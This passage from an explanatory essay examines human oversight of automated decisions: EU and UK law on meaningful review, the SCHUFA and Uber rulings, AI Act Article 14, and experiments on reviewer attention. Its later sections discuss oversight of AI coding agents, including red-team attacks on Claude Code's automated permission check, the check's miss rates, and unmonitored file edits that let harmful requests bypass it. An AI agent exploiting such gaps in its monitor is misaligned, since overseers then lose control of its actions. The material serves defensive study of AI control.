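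The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they finalised in 2018. They wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The British regulator, the ICO, applies a similar test, and in 2025 the UK Parliament wrote the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into law.

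The busy clerk fails this test because she sees only a one-line summary and can't return a claim without her manager's signature. The clerk in the quiet office passes. These criteria are useful because an outsider can check most of them by looking at the screen, the staffing and the office rules, without working out what a reviewer was thinking.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal applied the principle to Uber, which had shut drivers out of its app over suspected fraud and argued that its staff had reviewed those decisions. The court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. Uber had to supply the evidence, which matters because drivers have no access to the logs that would show how carefully anyone reviewed their cases.

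#### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a December 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to meet their payments. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the lender made the decision.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. According to the referring German court, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also worried that applicants would lack protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, because they would have to ask the lender for an explanation, and only SCHUFA knew how the score had been calculated.

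This rule depends on effective rather than nominal autonomy. The bank keeps the formal power to decide, but the legal test is how far the score determines the result. The case concerned two separate companies, so it doesn't settle how the rule applies inside a single organisation, but the reasoning seems to fit the benefits program quite well.

"Draws strongly" is still an imperfect test for rubber-stamping, because a careful lender may also follow an accurate score nearly every time. As with the Spanish police and VioGén, the rate of agreement alone can't show whether people are rubber-stamping the scores.

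An organisation that falls under Article 22 doesn't necessarily have to stop automating. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the result. She therefore gets a human review after the automated decision, but usually only if she requests it. Few people might do so, and Cigna expected few of its patients to.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

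The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 depend on what a system is for. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes programs that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, along with many systems used in hiring, credit and policing. Adding a clerk doesn't by itself take a system off the list. The Act exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only do preparatory work, but never systems that profile people. It also excludes purely military systems, so it doesn't govern military targeting.

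Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this have to be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
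- stop the system safely.

A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues think effective oversight needs, particularly causal power and epistemic access. The busy office would probably breach them, since its clerk has too little information and support to judge a claim. But Article 14 mainly concerns what a design makes possible. A supplier might comply fully by delivering a program with a clear screen, full records and a working override, and an office could then give its clerk 900 claims a day. The case against the office would rest on general words such as "support", because the Act sets no minimum time per decision and no detection rate.

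The provision on automation bias is even weaker. Reviewers who know about the bias still show it, as the Pakistani physicians did after their course, so being aware of it is a poor substitute for evidence that they catch errors.

For some systems that identify people from a distance, such as by face recognition, the Act bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this in policing, migration and border control. If each person wrongly accepts 40% of false matches, 16% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but the figure could stay close to 40% when the same blurred photographs mislead both.

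The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's legislators agreed that year to postpone them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including benefits, hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, people in the EU who object to a rubber-stamped decision must rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

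### Do these rules make flawed systems respectable?

Ben Green found that people generally couldn't perform the oversight that 41 government policies assigned to them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that such policies can make things worse by legitimising systems that governments shouldn't be using. An agency can adopt a flawed program and answer its critics by pointing to the person who checks it. That person is also convenient to blame when the program does harm, much like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones.

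Eric Loomis challenged his sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had consulted a risk score whose maker kept the method secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled that judges could keep using such scores if the scores came with written warnings about their limits and did not determine the sentence. The court accepted the secret score partly because the judge had discretion over the sentence, but it had no measure of how much the scores influenced judges.

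Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the program.

Green's doubts about reviewers don't hold everywhere, since the hotline workers in Allegheny County corrected their program's mistakes. But nobody could have known that from the county's policy, so the case also supports his demand for evidence about each system.

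Another reply is that people in these processes do more than catch errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list other roles, such as treating the affected person with dignity, slowing a process down and taking responsibility for it. They want lawmakers to specify which role the human is meant to fill. A tenant might reasonably want to explain her situation to someone who can change the decision, even if that makes decisions no more accurate on average, but the clerk in the busy office can't give her that chance either.

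The better answer to Green, I would have thought, lies in what the Uber drivers achieved.

The people affected could challenge a symbolic review because the law required a real one. If lawmakers dropped the requirement, an agency short of money might keep its program anyway, and those people would lose a ground for complaint. This argument supports rules that courts and regulators enforce against token approval, but not policies that require only a person's presence. Green's criticism is hardest to answer for those policies.

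His alternative could also fail in the way he describes. A committee that must approve hundreds of programs using documents the agencies wrote themselves may have as little time and information for each program as the busy clerk has for each claim.

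## Which changes make human review effective?

Spending fifteen minutes on each of the busy clerk's claims would take thirty clerks, so most proposals for better review try to make better use of an organisation's existing reviewers. Researchers have tested some of these changes in experiments, with mixed results. Others are sensible, but nobody has yet compared them with the alternatives.

### Judging before seeing the answer

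In the mammography experiment, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, who saw each suggestion along with the image. A hospital could hide the suggestion until the radiologist has recorded her own rating. The machine's mistake then can't affect her first reading, and she can look again at any image where the two ratings differ.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs of this kind, which they called cognitive forcing functions. The designs reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but participants gave the most effective ones the worst ratings.

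Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people made psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of medical diagnosis, compared giving clinicians the AI's opinion first with giving it as a second opinion. Clinicians who got it first scored 85%, and those who got it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the group that got it first scored 8.9 points higher. Clinicians without the AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%.

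This AI did better than the unaided clinicians, so keeping their judgment independent also deprived them of good advice. But an average score doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes each group caught, which matters more at a checkpoint. Judging before seeing the AI's advice makes most sense where the reviewer has information the AI lacks, and where a missed error does far more harm than a slow decision.

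It also takes about as long as doing the task without help, which rules it out for 900 claims a day. The user of a coding agent can't do it for individual commands, because she would have to guess what the agent will propose. Prompts can still make her think about the agent's plan. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares prompts that ask people to name an assumption behind one step of a plan, or say what would happen if its most critical step failed.

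### A second reader

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because some proposals are hard for everybody and both reviewers miss them.

Ghanem proposes a way to measure how independent a checking system is from the system whose work it checks. A tester divides the rate at which the checker misses the first system's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws planted from elsewhere. A ratio of one indicates independence. A checker that misses 60% of the system's own flaws but 20% of the planted ones has a ratio of three, and anyone who relied on the 20% figure would badly overestimate the protection. Buying the checker from a different company may not help much, since both companies may have trained their models on much the same public text.

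In many breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and an arbitrator settles disagreements. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* replaced the first reader with an AI. Final accuracy was 80.8%, compared with 85.0% when a person read first, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. But when the first opinion was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. They also overruled the AI in a few cases where it had correctly flagged a cancer. The sample contained more cancers than ordinary screening does, which may have kept the readers alert.

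Reducing work at one stage of review can add work at another. The same paper describes a trial by Dembrower and colleagues that replaced the second radiologist with an AI. This halved the number of independent human readings and found about as many cancers, but sent 38% more cases to arbitration. Arbitration also happens only when readers disagree. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, which concerns photographs of the eye, points out that arbitration can't correct an AI's error if the human readers share it.

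### Planted cases as part of the job

Airport screeners encounter fake threats throughout their careers. An office could likewise plant bad proposals every day among those its reviewers check, both to keep the reviewers alert and to measure their performance. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and planted proposals would make bad ones more common.

Suppose one proposal in a hundred is bad. Planting ten more bad proposals for every hundred real ones raises the share of bad proposals to 10% and the workload by a tenth. In Wolfe's experiment, people missed few targets when half of the images contained one. Reaching that share would take 98 planted proposals for every hundred real ones, which would nearly double the workload. Nobody has established how many planted proposals an office would need.

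The evidence that planting cases keeps reviewers alert is indirect. Ghanem cites Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that experts stopped checking automation that was reliably right and became vigilant again when its reliability varied. The coding-agent experiment, in which people caught more silent defects straight after a visible failure, also suggests this effect, but it was very small. Planted cases may also just make reviewers more suspicious of everything.

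### Consequences in place of commands

A permission prompt could state which files a command will change, whether a backup exists and who will be able to see the result. People who read plain-language prompts stopped far more bad actions than Anthropic's testers did, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without a close look, but this may be because careful people do both. Wu and colleagues only hypothesize that previews would improve people's decisions and not just their confidence.

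Better evidence comes from a machine reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the automated check in Claude Code, and Anthropic strengthened the check mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A human reviewer presumably needs the same context, since uploading code to a private repository is routine but uploading it to a public one is a leak.

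Something other than the agent should produce the preview, because the agent's description might leave out what matters. Separate software could run the command on an isolated copy of the system and list the changes. This is slower, and it won't reveal effects that occur only in the live system.

### Fewer approvals, matched to risk

Many systems require human approval for every action or, once the user loses patience, for none. An alternative is to allow harmless actions without approval, require it for risky ones and forbid a few outright.

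Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, from documentation to security. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. An agent's autonomy therefore depended much more on who was using it than on what it was doing, which is a good reason for teams to agree on agents' permissions rather than leave them to each developer.

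Ghanem suggests five criteria for setting an AI agent's permissions: how much harm a wrong action would do, whether anyone can undo it, whether there is time for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. Under these rules, an agent could test software for flaws in an isolated environment without asking. It would need a person's approval to change the code that controls who can log in, and only people could change the permission rules.

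Claude Code has a category of this strictest kind. Its automated check is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave automatic mode or run the command herself.

No experiment has tested Ghanem's scheme or the similar one that Wu and colleagues recommend. Fewer requests should leave people more attention for each one, and Claude Code's users do reject 39% of plans. But in the August experiment with the simulated assistant, people judged the actions a model flagged no better than when they were prompted about every action.

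### A worked example with 400 requests

A hypothetical team's agents send it 400 requests a day, ten of which are harmful. The team has 400 minutes to review them, and a proper review takes ten minutes, so it can review 40 requests properly or all 400 for a minute each. Assume that reviewers stop 14% of the harmful requests they review for one minute, about the rate among Anthropic's testers, and 90% of those they review for ten.

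If the team reviews all 400 requests quickly, it stops 1.4 harmful requests a day and lets 8.6 through. A sorting program could instead pick the 40 requests it rates riskiest for proper review and let the other 360 go ahead unread. The result depends on how many of the harmful requests are among the 40.

| Harmful requests the sorter picks | Stopped per day | Let through per day |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
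| 50% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 16% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| 10% (random choice) | 0.9 | 9.1 |

The 83% corresponds to the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported for its check in March. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate, particularly because the system did not monitor file edits. If 40% of the team's harmful requests took a route the sorter didn't check, a sorter that picked 83% of the rest would pick only about half of the total.

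Even so, the sorter has to find only 16% of the harmful requests to match quick review, though three of the assumptions make this look easier than it is.

The sorter must not raise too many false alarms. If it flags 83% of the harmful requests but also 20% of the acceptable ones, 86 requests reach the reviewers, who then have less than five minutes for each.

The reviewers must also use their ten minutes well. If they stop only 54% of the harmful requests that reach them, as people did with the actions the model flagged in the August experiment, they will stop 4.5 a day with the best sorter in the table, instead of 7.5.

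Finally, the sorter must not miss the worst cases. Suppose nine of the harmful requests would each do one unit of damage and the tenth would do a hundred. A sorter that always picks the nine and misses the tenth finds 90% of the harmful requests, but the team prevents only about 8 units of damage a day. The team would prevent about 15 on average if it looked at every request for a minute instead.

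The team therefore needs to know what its sorter misses. It could use five of its 40 reviews to check randomly chosen unread requests, but with the best sorter in the table it would find a missed harmful request only about once every two months. Planting known harmful requests before the sorting step would show what the sorter misses much sooner.

### Actions that people can undo

Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important of the five criteria because a mistake matters less if someone can reverse it. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 34 of 175 responses mentioned rollback, isolated environments or other ways to limit damage. One developer would give an agent broad freedom if it were hard for the agent to cause "a large, silent failure".

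An undo button helps only if someone notices the mistake while the button still works. Some designs avoid this problem by reversing actions automatically. A security program can block a suspicious internet address for an hour and then let the block expire unless a person renews it. A software update can go to a few machines first and reverse itself if automatic tests fail.

Keeping old versions takes storage, and holding an email for ten minutes delays it. Some effects also spread beyond the organisation's control. A benefits office can restore a payment it wrongly stopped, but not the tenancy a family lost in the meantime. No experiment in this literature compares undo systems with prior approval, though the case for undo systems depends less on human attention than the case for most other remedies.

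### Volume caps and freedom to refuse

The best evidence for capping how much one person reviews is that Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But they stopped few even at the start, so a cap alone would probably achieve little. Requests above the cap would either have to wait, which slows work down, or go ahead without review, in which case somebody should record them as unreviewed.

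A cap also makes the work of supervision visible. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least five of ten supervision tasks very or extremely demanding. Wu and colleagues want managers to count supervision as work and set aside time for it.

Having enough time does little to help reviewers who are penalized for saying no. Half of the developers in the survey sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and those who did so more often tended to feel more pressure to keep up with others. The correlation was weak and doesn't show which came first. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that protects some reviewers when they refuse and not others.

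An organisation can at least stop making refusal harder than approval. The clerk in the busy office has to write a reason only when she returns a claim. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), one group of students had to give a brief reason for each AI writing suggestion, whether they accepted or rejected it. A rule like that removes the clerk's incentive to approve, though at 900 claims a day the reasons would soon become a formality too. More refusals will also cause more needless delays, which managers have to tolerate if they want the useful refusals.

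### Waiting before using a new model

AI companies could also give reviewers more time by delaying some uses of a new system. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed such a delay for AI research in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models would build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. No one could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

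Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors, and adds that Amodei may extend it.

The evidence so far consists of forecasts. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used a model from the AI Futures Project, so the two forecasts don't independently confirm each other. Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers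 keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Critics consider the trial far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. At fourteen days per generation, the total would be 84 days.

For human review, what people learn during the delay matters more than its length, but nobody has published evidence on what they learn. The closest case is Anthropic's separate decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said this helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests that a delay can be useful when staff are assigned to make use of the time.

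The rule could also be hard to enforce. A company might release several small upgrades, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last, and Lifland's forecast optimistically assumes that the wait would apply to every one. Anthropic's version covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, so staff could presumably use a new model for safety work during the 14 days, and some of the tools they build might speed up other research. A company that waits alone also loses ground to its rivals, which is a good reason to apply the rule to every company.

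### When nobody can judge well enough

Some decisions come too fast for any reviewer, involve too much information, or depend on facts the reviewer can't obtain. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight may then create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. Ghanem argues that review by an operator who lacks the skill, information or time to assess an action should not count as oversight.

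The organisation then has to either restrict the system or openly accept that the system is making the decisions. Restriction is better when mistakes are serious and permanent and no independent check exists. For example, the captain's army could use its program only in the desert or stop using it.

Open autonomy is reasonable for actions that do little harm, are easy to reverse and have a reliable independent check. Ghanem gives the example of software that ranks security alerts without acting on them. Requiring human approval there would add little besides delay. People would still decide what the software is for, answer for its results and be able to stop it, and they could use the time saved to audit a sample of its work.

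The benefits office could combine these changes. It might let the program pay claims without the clerk's approval, publish how often the program pays the wrong amount, and send every proposed refusal to the clerk, since a wrong refusal can make a family lose its home. She can properly judge thirty refusals a day. If the program proposes two hundred, the office will have to hire more clerks, stop the program from refusing claims, or tell the tenants that a program refused their claims.
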